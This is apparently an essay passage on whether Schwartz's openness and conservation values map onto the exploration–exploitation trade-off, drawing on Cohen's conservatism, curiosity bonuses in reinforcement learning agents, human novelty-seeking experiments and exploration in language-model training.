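### Keeping a thing because it exists

The British philosopher Michael Oakeshott thought that enjoyment of this kind was central to being conservative. He described a disposition to prefer the tried to the untried. This resembles exploitation, but such a person values the present because it is familiar, not because she thinks it better than every alternative, according to a passage quoted in *Michael Oakeshott on being a conservative*. Her attitude is "Stay with me because I am attached to you." Unlike an exploiter, she also prefers familiar loyalties to "more profitable attachments", according to a passage that Monk (2021) discusses in *A Shott in the Dark*.

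Oakeshott expects the conservative disposition to come more naturally to the old, because they know better what their world has to offer. This resembles the idea that people explore less as they learn more. But the old people he describes have learned how much there is to enjoy in what they have, and they could know this without comparing it with anything else.

G. A. Cohen, a Marxist, developed a similar thought into an argument. *Rescuing conservatism* (Cohen, 2011) defends a bias towards keeping what is valuable, even when something more valuable could replace it. His main example is a fine statue that someone must destroy to make a slightly better one. McPherson, in *Existential Conservatism*, cites Cohen as proof that this attitude needn't go with conservative politics.

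1. Some things, such as the statue, are valuable in themselves and not only for what they lead to.
2. Responding properly to such a thing means caring about the thing, and not only about the amount of value in it.
3. Someone who happily destroys the statue for a slightly better one cares only about the amount, and treats the statue as a container for it.
4. So there is a reason to keep the statue even if the replacement would be somewhat better, though a large enough gain can outweigh this reason.

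*Cohen-Conservatism revisited* (2008), a report on a workshop at which Cohen spoke, distinguishes passing something up from giving it up. A collector choosing between a Tintoretto and a slightly better Picasso might happily take the Picasso. If she already owned and cherished the Tintoretto, she might refuse to swap. Cohen remarks that a person can decide to value something until a better thing comes along, but can't decide to cherish it in that conditional way.

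Bader (2013), in his review of Cohen's *Finding Oneself in the Other*, puts the bias into a formula. A new thing *y* should replace an existing thing *x* only if

*y* − *x* > Δ(*x*),

where Δ(*x*) is the extra weight that *x* has because it exists. If the statue is worth 10 and its extra weight is 2, a replacement must be worth more than 12. Cohen offers no figure. In a passage that Harry (2007) quotes in *The Truth in Conservatism*, he declines to say how far people should act on the conservative reason when it conflicts with others.

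### Objections to Cohen

Nebel (2021), in *Conservatisms about the Valuable*, thinks the third step doesn't follow. Suppose you treasure a dress because Princess Diana wore it, and you lose it but gain another of hers that you treasure equally. You could accept the exchange without having seen the first dress as a mere container. Cohen's principle also seems too broad. A pleasant sensation is good in itself, but nobody has reason to keep one when a slightly better one is available.

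The other difficulty Nebel raises is about restoration. He imagines that All Souls, Cohen's college at Oxford, admits undergraduates, hosts children's parties and becomes a Christian rock label. Cohen would surely want to change it back, yet his principle favours whatever exists now. Quigley (2024), in *Conservatism and Justified Attachment*, replies that the example is weak because the new college is plainly worse. He agrees, however, that a conservative should sometimes want a lost thing back in place of an equally good successor.

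Bader objects that the replacement will exist too, once someone makes it. If anything that exists gets an extra weight of 2, destroying a statue worth 10 for one worth 11 counts as a loss beforehand (12 against 11) and a gain afterwards (12 against 13). The bias can also stop an owner from correcting a mistake. Suppose she could replace the original statue with one worth 11.5 or one worth 13. By this weighting, she should reject the statue worth 11.5 and accept the one worth 13. But if she wrongly takes the statue worth 11.5, it counts as 13.5 once it exists, and she should then refuse the one worth 13. An exploiter who knew all the values would choose the best statue regardless of which she owned first.

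If a good thing counts for more because it exists, perhaps a bad thing does too. An eyesore worth −10 would then count as −12, so replacing it with one worth −11 would seem an improvement. The new eyesore would count as −13, so replacing it with one worth −12 would also seem an improvement, and so on, though each swap would make things worse. Cohen could limit the bias to good things, but Bader thinks he would then have to explain why bad things are different.

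These objections concern whether people ought to have the bias, while the claim about Schwartz's values depends on whether they do. Sass (2021), in *Value Conservatism and Its Challenge to Consequentialism*, makes a point relevant to both questions. Many of Cohen's examples are things with a history, and someone trying to maximise value can count that history as part of each thing's value. On this view, the new statue isn't better, so the owner who keeps the old one is still maximising value.

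O'Brien (2022), in *Conservatism Reconsidered*, tries to separate Cohen's bias from such explanations by comparing two imagined histories. In the first, a valuable thing has always existed until a certain moment, when it is destroyed. In the second, the same thing comes into existence at that moment and lasts forever. It exists for equally long in both, but is destroyed only in the first. Anyone who prefers the second seems to care about preservation as such. Quigley grants that some people may have this preference, but doubts that such an abstract preference explains the strong and common reluctance to replace things.

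Quigley's own explanation is that people grow attached to things that are part of their lives, including things of no special value, and find it painful to lose them. Some attachment is worth having, because a person who is always ready to switch to something better may never be content. This comes close to saving the claim, since a habit of sticking with what one has might work out better overall than endless comparison. But such a habit is useful because it stops people from searching, whether or not they have found the best option.

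The philosopher Samuel Scheffler also bases conservatism on attachment. In Nebel's summary, Scheffler holds that to value something is to be attached to it, and that people can become attached only to things they are acquainted with, so they can't yet be attached to a replacement that doesn't exist, however good it will be. In *The Normativity of Tradition*, Scheffler discusses why people follow traditions. He accepts that traditions can store experience, but adds that they can also express loyalty and let people take part in something that began before them and will outlast them. Kumar (2018), in *Scheffler, Tradition and Value*, objects that such reasons explain why people follow traditions without showing that it is rational to value tradition for its own sake, but a theory of what people value needs only the explanation.

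### Would she switch?

Suppose someone becomes convinced that another option would do better at everything her tradition does for her, and that switching would involve no effort or risk. If she was exploiting, she kept the tradition only because it was the best option she knew, so she must switch. Burke's and Hayek's defence of tradition gives her no reason to refuse, though both would doubt that anyone could prove this. Cohen's conservative may refuse unless the gain is large.

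The proof has to concern results. Naskapi hunters in Labrador used to heat a caribou's shoulder blade and read the cracks as a map of where to hunt. Henrich thinks the ritual probably worked by making their choices random, so that caribou couldn't learn to avoid them. If someone had convinced the hunters that bones can't predict the future, they might have gone back to their favourite places and caught less. They would have abandoned a good practice because they had learned that their explanation of it was false. (Their random choices weren't exploration either, since the point was to be unpredictable and not to learn.)

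Switching costs can also make an exploiter look attached to what exists. The table reuses the example of the statue worth 10 and adds a case in which a fire destroys it and the insurer supplies a better one. Here, a sacred value is one that its holder refuses to trade for any amount of ordinary goods.

| Owner | Offered one worth 11 | Offered one worth 13 | After the fire, given one worth 11 |
|---|---|---|---|
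| Exploiter | Switches | Switches | Is pleased |
| Exploiter with a switching cost of 2 | Keeps | Switches | Is pleased |
| Cohen's conservative, with a bias of 2 | Keeps | Switches with some regret | Regrets the loss |
| Holder of a sacred value | Keeps | Keeps | Regrets the loss |

Sass's point complicates the question. A woman who bakes her grandmother's bread may count the fact that the recipe was her grandmother's as part of what it does for her. If so, no new recipe could do better at everything. We could call her choice exploitation, but it wouldn't involve a trade-off with exploration. She already knows that no untried recipe can have come from her grandmother, so trying one could teach her nothing on this point.

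In 1988 the economists William Samuelson and Richard Zeckhauser came close to testing the switching question. They asked people to imagine an inheritance and choose among investments, describing the odds of each and saying that the cost of moving the money was insignificant. An investment was still more popular when the inheritance was already in it. People therefore favour what they have even when there is nothing left to find out. But people don't cherish imaginary investments, so a dislike of losses or of making decisions is a likelier explanation than Cohen's. *Warrants to conserve* (2021) offers a version of Cohen's view in which the reason for keeping a thing depends on particular properties it has, rather than on a general bias towards the status quo.

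Research on sacred values is closer to real traditions. In 2007 Jeremy Ginges, Scott Atran and colleagues reported how Israeli settlers and Palestinians reacted to hypothetical peace deals that required giving up something they held sacred, such as land. Among people who refused to trade these things at all, adding money to the deal increased their anger and their support for violence, while a symbolic concession from the other side reduced their opposition. An exploiter should never like an offer less because it includes more money, so the result is good evidence that some attachments don't work like exploitation. But it comes from a violent conflict, and giving up land to an enemy is quite different from replacing a custom with a better one.

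People can also fail to switch before they have had time to become attached. In experiments that Henrich describes, children and adults watch someone open a puzzle box with some unnecessary steps, then copy those steps even after the experimenter tells them not to. They may suspect that the steps do something. If so, they are treating the procedure as stored knowledge and trusting it over the experimenter's word, which would make them exploiters who haven't accepted the proof.

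Schwartz's questionnaire doesn't distinguish a person who trusts customs as tested advice from one who is attached to them. Its tradition portrait describes someone who tries to follow the customs handed down by religion or family, and both could give the same answer. Schwartz's definition of tradition, however, concerns respect for customs rather than their usefulness, and a person can respect a custom while knowing that another would work better.

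## Curious machines, stimulation and self-direction

If openness to change is the exploration side of the exploration–exploitation trade-off, valuing stimulation and self-direction must amount to favouring exploration. Artificial agents are a good place to start, because engineers have built something like a liking for novelty into some of them and can see exactly what it does.

### A bonus for the unfamiliar

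In many tasks, a reinforcement learning agent gets no reward until it has done a long series of things right. In the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, rewards can be hundreds of steps apart even for a perfect player, so an agent that acts at random makes little progress. Researchers therefore add a second reward, which the agent generates for itself:

total = reward + β × bonus.

The bonus is higher for less familiar situations, and β sets how much it counts. Suppose the newcomer in the lunch example received a bonus of 1/√*n* on her *n*th visit to a place, with a β of 2. Her hundredth lunch at the café would be worth 7 + 0.2 = 7.2, and a first lunch next door 6 + 2 = 8. She would go next door even on her last day in town, when she could no longer use what she learned. In that respect the bonus works like a taste for novelty.

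The engineer adds the bonus only to get a better score, but the agent is trained to pursue the bonus as well as the score. This matches the earlier suggestion that evolution gave people likings in place of calculation. How much the bonus improves the score depends on how it is calculated.

Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Exploration by Random Network Distillation*, describe bonuses based on visit counts, such as 1/*n* and 1/√*n*, which are related to the upper confidence bounds of bandit theory. Simple counts work badly in video games because most screens never repeat exactly. A second kind of bonus grows with the agent's error as it learns to predict what will happen next. A third is information gain, the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the agent's beliefs after an observation and its beliefs before. Information gain is closest to what exploration is for, but it takes a lot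 of computation when the agent sees images.

The table compares the three for an agent that tosses a coin and starts out treating every probability of heads as equally likely. The fair coin has come up heads in 50 of its first 100 tosses. The prediction error is squared, and the information gain is the average the agent expects from its next toss.

| Bonus | Either coin, first toss | Fair coin, after 100 tosses | Two-headed coin, after 100 tosses |
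|---|---|---|---|
| Visit count (1/√*n*) | 1 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Prediction error | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.0001 |
| Information gain | 0.19 | 0.005 | 0.004 |

After 100 tosses, the agent has little left to learn about either coin, but it still gets the full prediction-error bonus for tossing the fair one.

### The noisy television

Burda and colleagues describe the same problem as a thought experiment. An agent that gets a bonus for prediction errors can stay in front of a television showing static indefinitely, because it will never learn to predict the next picture. Basing the bonus on how rarely the agent has seen a picture doesn't necessarily help, since each picture of static is new.

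In a companion paper, *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) trained agents on prediction error alone in 54 simulated environments. One version of the curious agent scored more points than a random agent in 75% of the Atari games, although its training ignored the score. The agents also tended to avoid dying, because death sent them back to the start of the game, which they could already predict. Someone watching might have thought they valued safety. But in a maze with a television that the agent controlled, it could collect bonuses for prediction error without making progress through the maze.

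The problem also arose in Montezuma's Revenge, a game with no television. In the version Burda and colleagues used, the game sometimes repeated the agent's last action at random. An agent with a prediction-error bonus ended up going back and forth between two rooms because it could never predict whether one more step would take it through the door. It averaged 400 points, while an agent with no bonus averaged 2,497.

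Their remedy, random network distillation, gives the agent something else to predict. A neural network with fixed random weights turns each screen into a list of numbers, and a second network learns to predict that list. The same screen always produces the same list, so the second network's errors shrink as similar screens come up again. An agent with this bonus averaged 8,152 points, compared with 4,753 for an average human player.

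Once the agent had collected all the rewards it could reliably get, it often kept jumping back and forth over a moving skull or stepping between laser gates. This looks like thrill-seeking, though nobody gave the agent a reward for danger. Burda and colleagues suggest that the agent does this because such dangerous moments are hard to reach and therefore stay rare in its experience.

Later researchers have tried to improve the bonus. *Self-supervised network distillation* (2023) points out that random network distillation stops rewarding exploration once the second network predicts too well. *Exploration by Random Distribution Distillation* (2025) draws the numbers to be predicted from a normal distribution, which is meant to make the bonus more consistent. Neither paper mainly addresses noise.

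In *Beyond Noisy-TVs*, Hou, An and Du (2025) instead reward an agent for learning progress. One model predicts what comes next, and a second estimates how wrong the previous version of the first model would have been. The agent's bonus is the improvement between versions. It gets no bonus for watching static, which is as unpredictable after an update as before, but it does get one for exploring a corridor while it is still learning the layout.

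Hou and colleagues tested this with a simulated car on a hill, measuring how much of the range of positions and speeds each agent covered. In one version, the agent could take an action that replaced its observations with random numbers.

| Bonus | Coverage without noise | Coverage with noise |
|---|---|---|
| Learning progress | 77% | 67% |
| Disagreement among several models | 91% | 61% |
| Prediction error, limited to what the agent can affect | 91% | 13% |
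| Random network distillation | 46% | 28% |

Learning progress performed best with noise, but four other methods outperformed it without noise, so protection against useless novelty seems to reduce useful exploration somewhat. The averages come from only five runs per method, and Hou and colleagues still call exploration around noisy televisions an open problem.

A liking for novelty is therefore a good substitute for seeking information only when new things are usually informative. If stimulation is a liking of this kind, it would be a rough form of exploration, and it would fail in cases like the noisy television.

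### Thrills and information in people

Schwartz defines stimulation by excitement as well as novelty, but either can occur without the other. A woman riding the same roller coaster for the fiftieth time knows every turn, so all the bonuses above would be small, but she still finds it exciting. Exploration can also be dull, as when someone reads the terms of five insurance policies before choosing one.

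A need for excitement should also be easier to satisfy than curiosity about a particular thing. After a morning on roller coasters, someone who wants stimulation should be less interested in trying a new café, but someone who wants to know whether its food is good should be as interested as before.

People can get stuck at something like a noisy television too. Modirshanechi, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Novelty as a drive of human exploration in complex stochastic environments*, had 57 people click through a network of 58 pictures to find a goal five times. Fifty of the pictures formed a section where two of the three buttons led to another picture at random and the third led out. Participants knew there were three goals, worth 2, 3 and 4 Swiss francs, but the network was set up so that each person would in practice always reach the same one.

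Participants who had found the 2-franc goal had reason to keep looking for a better one. They kept returning to the random section, and their searches didn't get shorter from one round to the next. Some people who had already found the 4-franc goal also spent time there, though they had nothing to gain. Confusion is an unlikely explanation, because most participants could draw the main connections afterwards. Their choices fitted a model based on seeking rarely seen pictures better than one based on seeking information gain, which predicts that they would have lost interest in the random section. Modirshanechi and colleagues compare this behaviour to endless scrolling on social media.

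This is fairly good evidence that novelty attracts people even when it teaches them nothing useful. It fits poorly with the learning-progress method, which Hou and colleagues based on evidence that people monitor how much they are learning. But clicking required little from participants besides time, and the study didn't measure whether people who value stimulation clicked more.

Sensation seeking is the personality trait closest to stimulation. *Testing the Associations Between Adult Playfulness and Sensation Seeking* lists the four parts into which the psychologist Marvin Zuckerman divided it: a liking for speed and danger, a liking for new experiences such as travel, a lack of inhibition, and a dislike of routine. Only the liking for new experiences has much to do with finding things out.

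Wong, Hauser and colleagues (2026), in *Stimulation uncertainty reveals distinct mechanisms of sensation seeking and impulsivity*, tested the trait in a game where stimulation carried no useful information. Their 527 participants first learned how much each of six objects paid, seeing the results of both the object they chose and the one they didn't. After that, choosing an object also had a 15%, 50% or 85% chance of setting off a colourful spinning animation unrelated to the payoffs.

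People higher in sensation seeking spread their choices over more of the objects (a correlation of 0.12) and earned less (−0.12). Wong and colleagues conclude that this was not adaptive information-seeking. Both correlations are small, each accounting for about 1% of the variation, and part of the pattern was less consistent choice. In an analysis of single choices, high scorers were also less put off by not knowing whether the animation would appear, but the study did not find the expected link between sensation seeking and each person's overall tolerance of such uncertainty.

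So sensation seeking can accompany behaviour that looks like exploration but fails the second of the four tests, which requires useful information. The experiment can't show whether the same people also explore more when information is useful. Researchers could test this by giving a sensation-seeking questionnaire to players of the horizon task. If the trait is only a taste for the unfamiliar, high scorers should favour the less-tested machine more than low scorers do, and by the same margin whether they have one choice left or six.

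Some evidence links novelty seeking, as a personality trait, to a novelty bonus like the ones engineers use. In *Striatal Activity Underlies Novelty-Based Choice in Humans*, people learning which pictures paid off behaved as if they started with higher expectations of unfamiliar ones. The brain's response to this bonus was stronger in people with higher novelty-seeking scores. This doesn't show that the trait is linked to the value of information.

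Seeking information doesn't seem to be a single tendency either. *The non-unitary nature of information preference* compared questionnaires with behaviour in a task about wanting to know secrets, and found at best a weak association. Across five studies in *Individual differences in information-seeking*, Kelly and Sharot (2021) found that people consider whether information will help them act, how it will make them feel, and whether it concerns things they often think about. Only the first of these motives is exploration in the bandit sense. The weight each person gave to the three was fairly stable over time, so two people could be equally curious by temperament while only one of them explores in that sense.

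### Who decides

Self-direction is largely about who makes the choice. A chemist whose manager orders her to test forty untried compounds explores all day without directing herself. A retired man who has eaten the same breakfast for thirty years may have chosen it himself, and would object strongly if his daughter started choosing for him.

One way to measure how much people value making their own decisions is to see how much money they give up to do so. Suppose a right answer pays 10. A woman thinks she would be right 60% of the time and an adviser 70%, and the adviser charges 0.5. She then expects 6 on average from answering herself and 6.5 from delegating, after the fee, so if she answers herself, she gives up 0.5 to keep control. But if she overrated herself and expected to be right 70% of the time, she would expect 7 from answering herself and would keep the decision for the money alone.

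Bobadilla-Suarez, Sunstein and Sharot (2017), in *The intrinsic value of choice*, therefore asked participants how good they thought they were at the task. Even allowing for their answers, participants kept control more often than was best for their earnings, both when they could gain money and when they could lose it. According to the paper, they seemed to know that these choices were not the best ones financially.

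Leotti and Delgado (2011), in *The Inherent Reward of Choice*, measured liking instead of payment. Participants liked a cue that signaled a choice more than one that signaled no choice, although the money at stake was the same. *A Reward-Based Framework of Perceived Control*, a review, reports that both humans and animals prefer having a choice even when it takes more effort and doesn't lead to a better outcome.

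None of this requires one option to be less familiar than the other, which is the first of the four tests. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues also rule out a lack of information as the explanation. Control is just as useful to an animal returning to a feeding place it knows as to one that is exploring, which weakens the defense that animals could have evolved to like control because it let them explore.

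Self-direction can conflict with security even when nobody is exploring. *Formalizing the fundamental Faustian bargain* argues that people who are bad at making decisions will give up their freedom of choice to coercive leaders in return for economic security. In Schwartz's circle, that freedom belongs to self-direction, which lies opposite security.

In *Choice Boosts Curiosity*, people either picked one of two lotteries or had one picked for them. They were more curious about the outcome when they had picked the lottery themselves, and more willing to wait to learn it. Giving people more control might therefore lead them to seek more information, but the result doesn't show that people want control in order to get information.

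### How much of self-direction is exploring?

Exploring is one of three activities in Schwartz's definition of self-direction, along with choosing and creating. The experiments on control measure choosing. Creating sometimes involves exploration, since an inventor often has to build something to learn whether it works, but a painter can also work in his own style for decades without trying to find anything out. The questionnaire's portrait of an original thinker is mainly about creating.

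Exploring therefore makes up perhaps a third of the definition of self-direction, or somewhat more if part of creating counts. It may matter even less in people's answers, because self-direction hardly differs with age. If people mostly had exploring in mind when they answered, older people should score clearly lower on self-direction, as they do on stimulation.

A simple choice could separate the wish to explore from the wish to decide for oneself. The newcomer could choose between lunch at an untried café, with a colleague picking the place and the dish, and lunch at her usual café, where she picks for herself. If she cares most about exploring and has many lunches ahead of her, she should choose the first, but she may stay with the food she knows if deciding matters most to her.

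## Where exploration sits in the training of AI systems

Engineers included a novelty bonus in the curious agents' reward. When language models explore, it is usually because of training settings that engineers choose.

### How the training works

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, assigning a probability to every possible next token at each step. After initial training on text, developers often train the model further with reinforcement learning, in which it answers prompts and receives a reward for each answer. The reward comes either from a second model that predicts which answers people will like or from a program that checks answers, for example to maths problems. *RL-finetuning LLMs from on- and off-policy data with a single algorithm* (2025) treats the model at this stage as a policy that turns prompts into responses.

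*Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (He, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a popular method called GRPO, in which the model answers the same prompt several times. The training program compares each answer's reward with the group's average. If two answers out of eight are right, the average reward is 0.25. Subtracting that average from each reward and dividing by the standard deviation gives each right answer a score of +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. The program then adjusts the model to make the tokens in the right answers more likely and those in the wrong answers less likely. If all eight answers are right, or all eight are wrong, every score is zero and the model learns nothing from that prompt.

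In its general form, the training pursues

expected reward + α × entropy − β × divergence from the reference model.

The reference model is an earlier version of the same model, usually the one that reinforcement learning started from. The divergence is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of ln(current probability ÷ reference probability) over the current model's answers. Engineers choose α and β, and often set one or both to zero.

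When α and β are both zero, the best policy always gives the highest-reward answer. The entropy term, weighted by α, rewards the model for spreading its choices. If only β is zero, the best policy is the softmax rule with temperature α. *PAEC* (2026) points out that a uniform push towards variety can make poor tokens more likely, because language models choose among so many tokens.

The divergence term keeps the model being trained close to the reference model. According to *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), this is useful because the reference model already writes fluently and follows instructions, and because the model that predicts people's preferences was trained on answers like the reference model's.

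### A pull towards the old policy

If α is zero, the best policy gives each answer a probability proportional to

reference probability × exp(reward/β).

Suppose the reference model takes an old action 90% of the time and a new one 10% of the time, and the old action has a reward of 0 and the new one 1. When β is 1, the weights are 0.9 for the old action and 0.1 × 2.718 = 0.272 for the new one, so the best policy takes the new action about 23% of the time. When β is 0.25, the new action's weight is 0.1 × e⁴ = 5.46, and its share rises to 86%.

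Nothing in this example is uncertain, so an exploiter would take the new action every time and earn 1, whereas the best policy with a β of 1 earns 0.23 on average. The pull towards the old action persists even though the new one is known to be better, so it isn't exploitation and is more like Cohen's attachment to existing things. But Cohen's owner keeps the statue until the gain passes a threshold, while this policy shifts gradually as the gain grows.

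A defender of the claim could reply that the reference model contains stored knowledge, as Burke thought customs did. *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) reads the formula as generalised Bayesian updating, with the reference model as the prior belief and the reward as the evidence. This reading is sensible when the reward is only a prediction of what people will like, since the prediction may be wrong.

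This reply partly fits practice, because engineers often drop the divergence term when a program can check the answers, but they have given other reasons for doing so. *DAPO* (2025), which describes a training system from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, argues that the restriction is unnecessary because a model learning to reason can move far from its starting point. A study by He and colleagues found that the term held back later progress. In any case, the formula applies the same pull toward the old policy however certain the reward is, so engineers must decide how far to trust that policy.

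The entropy term doesn't favour the new action either. With both terms, each action's weight becomes

(reference probability)^(β/(α + β)) × exp(reward/(α + β)).

Adding the entropy term with α equal to β raises the new action's share from 23% to 35% when β is 1, but lowers it from 86% to 71% when β is 0.25. The term moves the split closer to even, regardless of which action is newer.

The α and β terms aren't opposites, so α doesn't simply correspond to openness and β to conservation. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) shows that the divergence penalty equals an entropy bonus plus a pull towards actions to which the reference model gives high probability. Part of the penalty that keeps the model close to the reference model therefore also rewards variety.

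### The training procedure explores

The training procedure generates answers whose rewards aren't yet known and uses the results in later updates, all toward one objective. It therefore comes close to meeting the first, second and fourth tests. He and colleagues also found an early loss and a later gain, as in the newcomer's first visit next door. When they generated training answers at a temperature of 1 instead of a lower one, the model scored worse early in training but improved more in the end.

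The trained model doesn't necessarily value novelty. The engineers chose the temperature, and a model can give varied answers without preferring unfamiliar ones. Once training ends and the model's parameters are fixed, anything it learns from trying an unusual answer lasts only for the current conversation. The curious agents are more likely to have a taste for novelty.

### Entropy collapse

In reinforcement learning for reasoning, models often stop giving varied answers early in training, which researchers call entropy collapse. Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found this consistently when nobody intervened to prevent it, in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*. According to a summary of the paper, they trained eleven models with β set to zero. After 200 updates, about a twelfth of the training, entropy had fallen by 73% and the models had made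 76% of their eventual gain.

Cui and colleagues fitted the relation between a model's test score *R* and its entropy *H* with

*R* = −*a* × e^*H* + *b*,

where *a* and *b* are constants estimated from the training run. For illustration, let *a* be 30, *b* be 80 and the starting entropy 0.5. The model starts with a score of 30.5, reaches 45.7 after losing 73% of its entropy, and can't go above 50, its score when no entropy is left. On this account, the model pays for better performance with entropy and stops improving when it runs out.

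Jin, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models*, give good reason to doubt that a model must lose entropy to improve its score. They raised α whenever entropy fell below its level before training. Entropy dropped at first but then recovered to around that level, while the model's score on a mathematics competition kept rising and overtook that of a model trained without the adjustment. The correlation between entropy and average score also varied widely between tests, from −0.89 on a coding benchmark to 0.63 on an instruction-following benchmark. Cui and colleagues' formula therefore seems to describe training without intervention rather than a general law.

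A good bandit learner also narrows its choices, but entropy collapse can happen for a reason unrelated to the value of information. In *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR*, d'Aliberti, Abdulhai and colleagues (2026) explain that an answer that is common early on gets more practice, which makes it more common still. Suppose a model gives one right answer 40% of the time, a different right answer 20%, and a wrong answer 40%. If right answers earn 1 and wrong ones 0, the average reward is 0.6, and both right answers beat it by 0.4. The simplest training rule multiplies this difference by the answer's probability, so the common right answer gets a push of 0.16 and the rarer one only 0.08. One large update could change the three probabilities to 68%, 23% and 9%. The rarer answer's share of all right answers would then drop from a third to a quarter, even though it is just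 as good as the common one.

d'Aliberti and colleagues tested this on problems with several right solutions, such as colouring a graph, where a program can tell which solution the model found. They compared a small model, Qwen2.5-3B, before and after training with three methods on five kinds of problem. Its right answers became less varied in 14 of the 15 comparisons. In the worst case, the number of Python problems it solved in more than one way fell from 73 to 22 out of 128.

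Larger commercial models already gave answers with little variety. GPT-5.6 Sol answered 128 graph-colouring problems eight times each and was right every time, but found an average of only 1.16 different colourings per problem. d'Aliberti and colleagues didn't test the commercial models before reinforcement learning, so something other than that training could have caused the lack of variety.

Several remedies change how training treats rare answers. *DAPO* notes that the usual limit lets a token's probability rise by at most a fifth in one update. A token at 1% can reach only 1.2%, while one at 90% can rise almost to certainty. Its remedy, Clip-Higher, raises the limit to 28%. In *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy*, Huang, Xu and Li (2026) try to stop any single strategy from dominating, because they found that models that concentrate on one strategy can later fail badly. The table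 gives the main remedies. The results come from different models and tests, so they don't show which remedy is best.

| Remedy | What it does | Reported result |
|---|---|---|
| Clip-Higher (*DAPO*) | Lets rare tokens gain probability faster | Mathematics score rose from 36 to 38 |
| KL-Cov (verl's *Recipe* (2025)) | Restrains updates to the tokens that reduce entropy most | Average over seven tests rose from 45.8 to 52.2 |
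| Replay (d'Aliberti and colleagues) | Practises one example of each known solution equally often | Success within eight tries rose by 90%, with 1.9 times the effective number of solutions |
| Mesh Learning (Huang and colleagues) | Gives the model several strategies to learn from | Gains of up to 13.4 percentage points |

Clip-Higher, the change meant to prevent collapse, accounted for only two of the 20 points by which *DAPO* improved on its starting method. *STARE* (2026) reports that raising the temperature delays collapse but doesn't prevent it.

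For the claim, replay is the most interesting remedy because it preserves variety by keeping old successes. It resembles the rehearsal that protected old lessons in the two-weight network. d'Aliberti and colleagues also found that a larger β preserved more variety, although it usually lowered accuracy. In both cases, keeping something from the past makes the model's choices more varied, which makes it harder to equate conservation with a lack of exploration.

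That variety can be useful when circumstances change. When d'Aliberti and colleagues removed an option from a problem, such as a colour or an ingredient, models trained with replay were more likely to have another valid answer.

### Systems that learn to explore

In meta-reinforcement learning, a system trains on many tasks with several attempts at each, and its reward depends on all the attempts, so it can learn to use early attempts to do better in later ones. Jiang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Meta-RL Induces Exploration in Language Agents*, trained the small language model Qwen3-4B this way, with up to three attempts per task. After each failure, the model wrote a note about what went wrong and could read it during the next attempt. Its parameters didn't change between attempts, so it had to learn from its notes and the record of its moves.

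A discount factor *g* sets how much later attempts count, much as *d* did in the bandit problem. Suppose a model has up to three attempts at a task and stops once it succeeds. One plan succeeds half the time on each attempt, but the model learns nothing from it. Another always fails on the first attempt but shows the model how to succeed on the second. The first plan is worth 0.5 + 0.25*g* + 0.125*g*² and the second is worth *g*, so exploring is worth more only if *g* is above about 0.76.

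The table compares Jiang and colleagues' model with the best of the ordinary methods they tested. In Sokoban the player pushes boxes around a grid, and in Webshop it searches for products in a simulated online shop.

| Task | Training | Success within one attempt | Within two | Within three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minesweeper | Ordinary | 52.0% | 54.9% | 55.1% |
| Minesweeper | Meta | 44.1% | 66.4% | 74.4% |
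| Webshop | Ordinary | 73.4% | 74.6% | 75.2% |
| Webshop | Meta | 67.8% | 84.4% | 89.1% |
| Sokoban | Ordinary | 41.6% | 43.6% | 44.1% |
| Sokoban | Meta | 42.4% | 52.0% | 55.9% |

In Minesweeper and Webshop, the meta-trained model did worse on the first attempt and much better by the third, as we would expect if it gave up some early success to learn. Sokoban is weaker evidence of exploration because the player can see the whole board, so the improvement may just come from correcting mistakes in planning.

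The untrained model varied its sequences of moves the most, the model with ordinary training varied them the least, and the meta-trained model was in between. But the untrained model solved only 4.5% of the Minesweeper games on its first attempt and 8.6% within three attempts. Variety is therefore a poor measure of exploration, because a model can vary its moves without learning from them.

Jiang and colleagues also tried different discount factors. A value of 0.9 worked best in Minesweeper and 0.6 in the other two tasks, so a higher discount factor, which lengthens the horizon, didn't always improve success. Bandit theory predicts more exploration with a longer horizon, not a higher success rate within three attempts, so this result doesn't contradict it. A stricter test would be to tell the trained model how many attempts it had left, as in the horizon task with people, and check whether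 it explored less before its last one.

What the model learned also carried over to some new tasks. After training on jobs such as cleaning and heating objects in a simulated household, it succeeded at cooling them 81% of the time, compared with 58% after ordinary training. This is some evidence that the model learned a general strategy, but a value in Schwartz's sense would have to guide its choices across situations that differ much more.

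### What the claim predicts

If the claim holds for artificial learners too, we can make four predictions about trained systems.

1. Their choices narrow as training proceeds.
2. They explore more when their training rewards success over a long horizon.
3. Those that state more openness also explore more.
4. They show no conformity or tradition without social data or social reward.

Training for reward makes successful answers more common, and common answers then get more practice, which narrows the model's choices further. This would happen whether or not human values have anything to do with exploration, so the results on entropy collapse give almost no support to the claim that openness to change and conservation are a case of the exploration–exploitation trade-off.

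Bandit theory alone predicts that systems trained over longer horizons will explore more, whether or not openness to change and conservation are a case of the exploration–exploitation trade-off. If these systems didn't explore more, that would count against the idea that artificial learners face the same trade-off as people. But if they do, that isn't evidence for or against the idea that people who value openness are explorers.

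If conservation were simply exploitation, a system that learned alone could show all of it, including conformity and tradition. The prediction about those two values therefore fits only a weaker version of the claim, in which they also depend on other people. Schwartz's theory makes the same prediction without the idea of exploration, because he derives conformity partly from the demands of living with others.

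Language models can't provide a clean test of this prediction because their reference models learned from human writing and their rewards may depend on human approval. A better subject would be an agent that learns a game alone, with β set to zero. Otherwise the divergence term could keep the agent close to its earlier behavior, which might look like tradition even though no group had passed anything down.

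The link between stated openness and exploration is the most informative of the four, because nothing in the training objective connects a system's answers about values with how it explores. But a language model could learn the connection from text in which adventurous people try new things, so it would be weak evidence for the claim if a model explored after being told to be adventurous.

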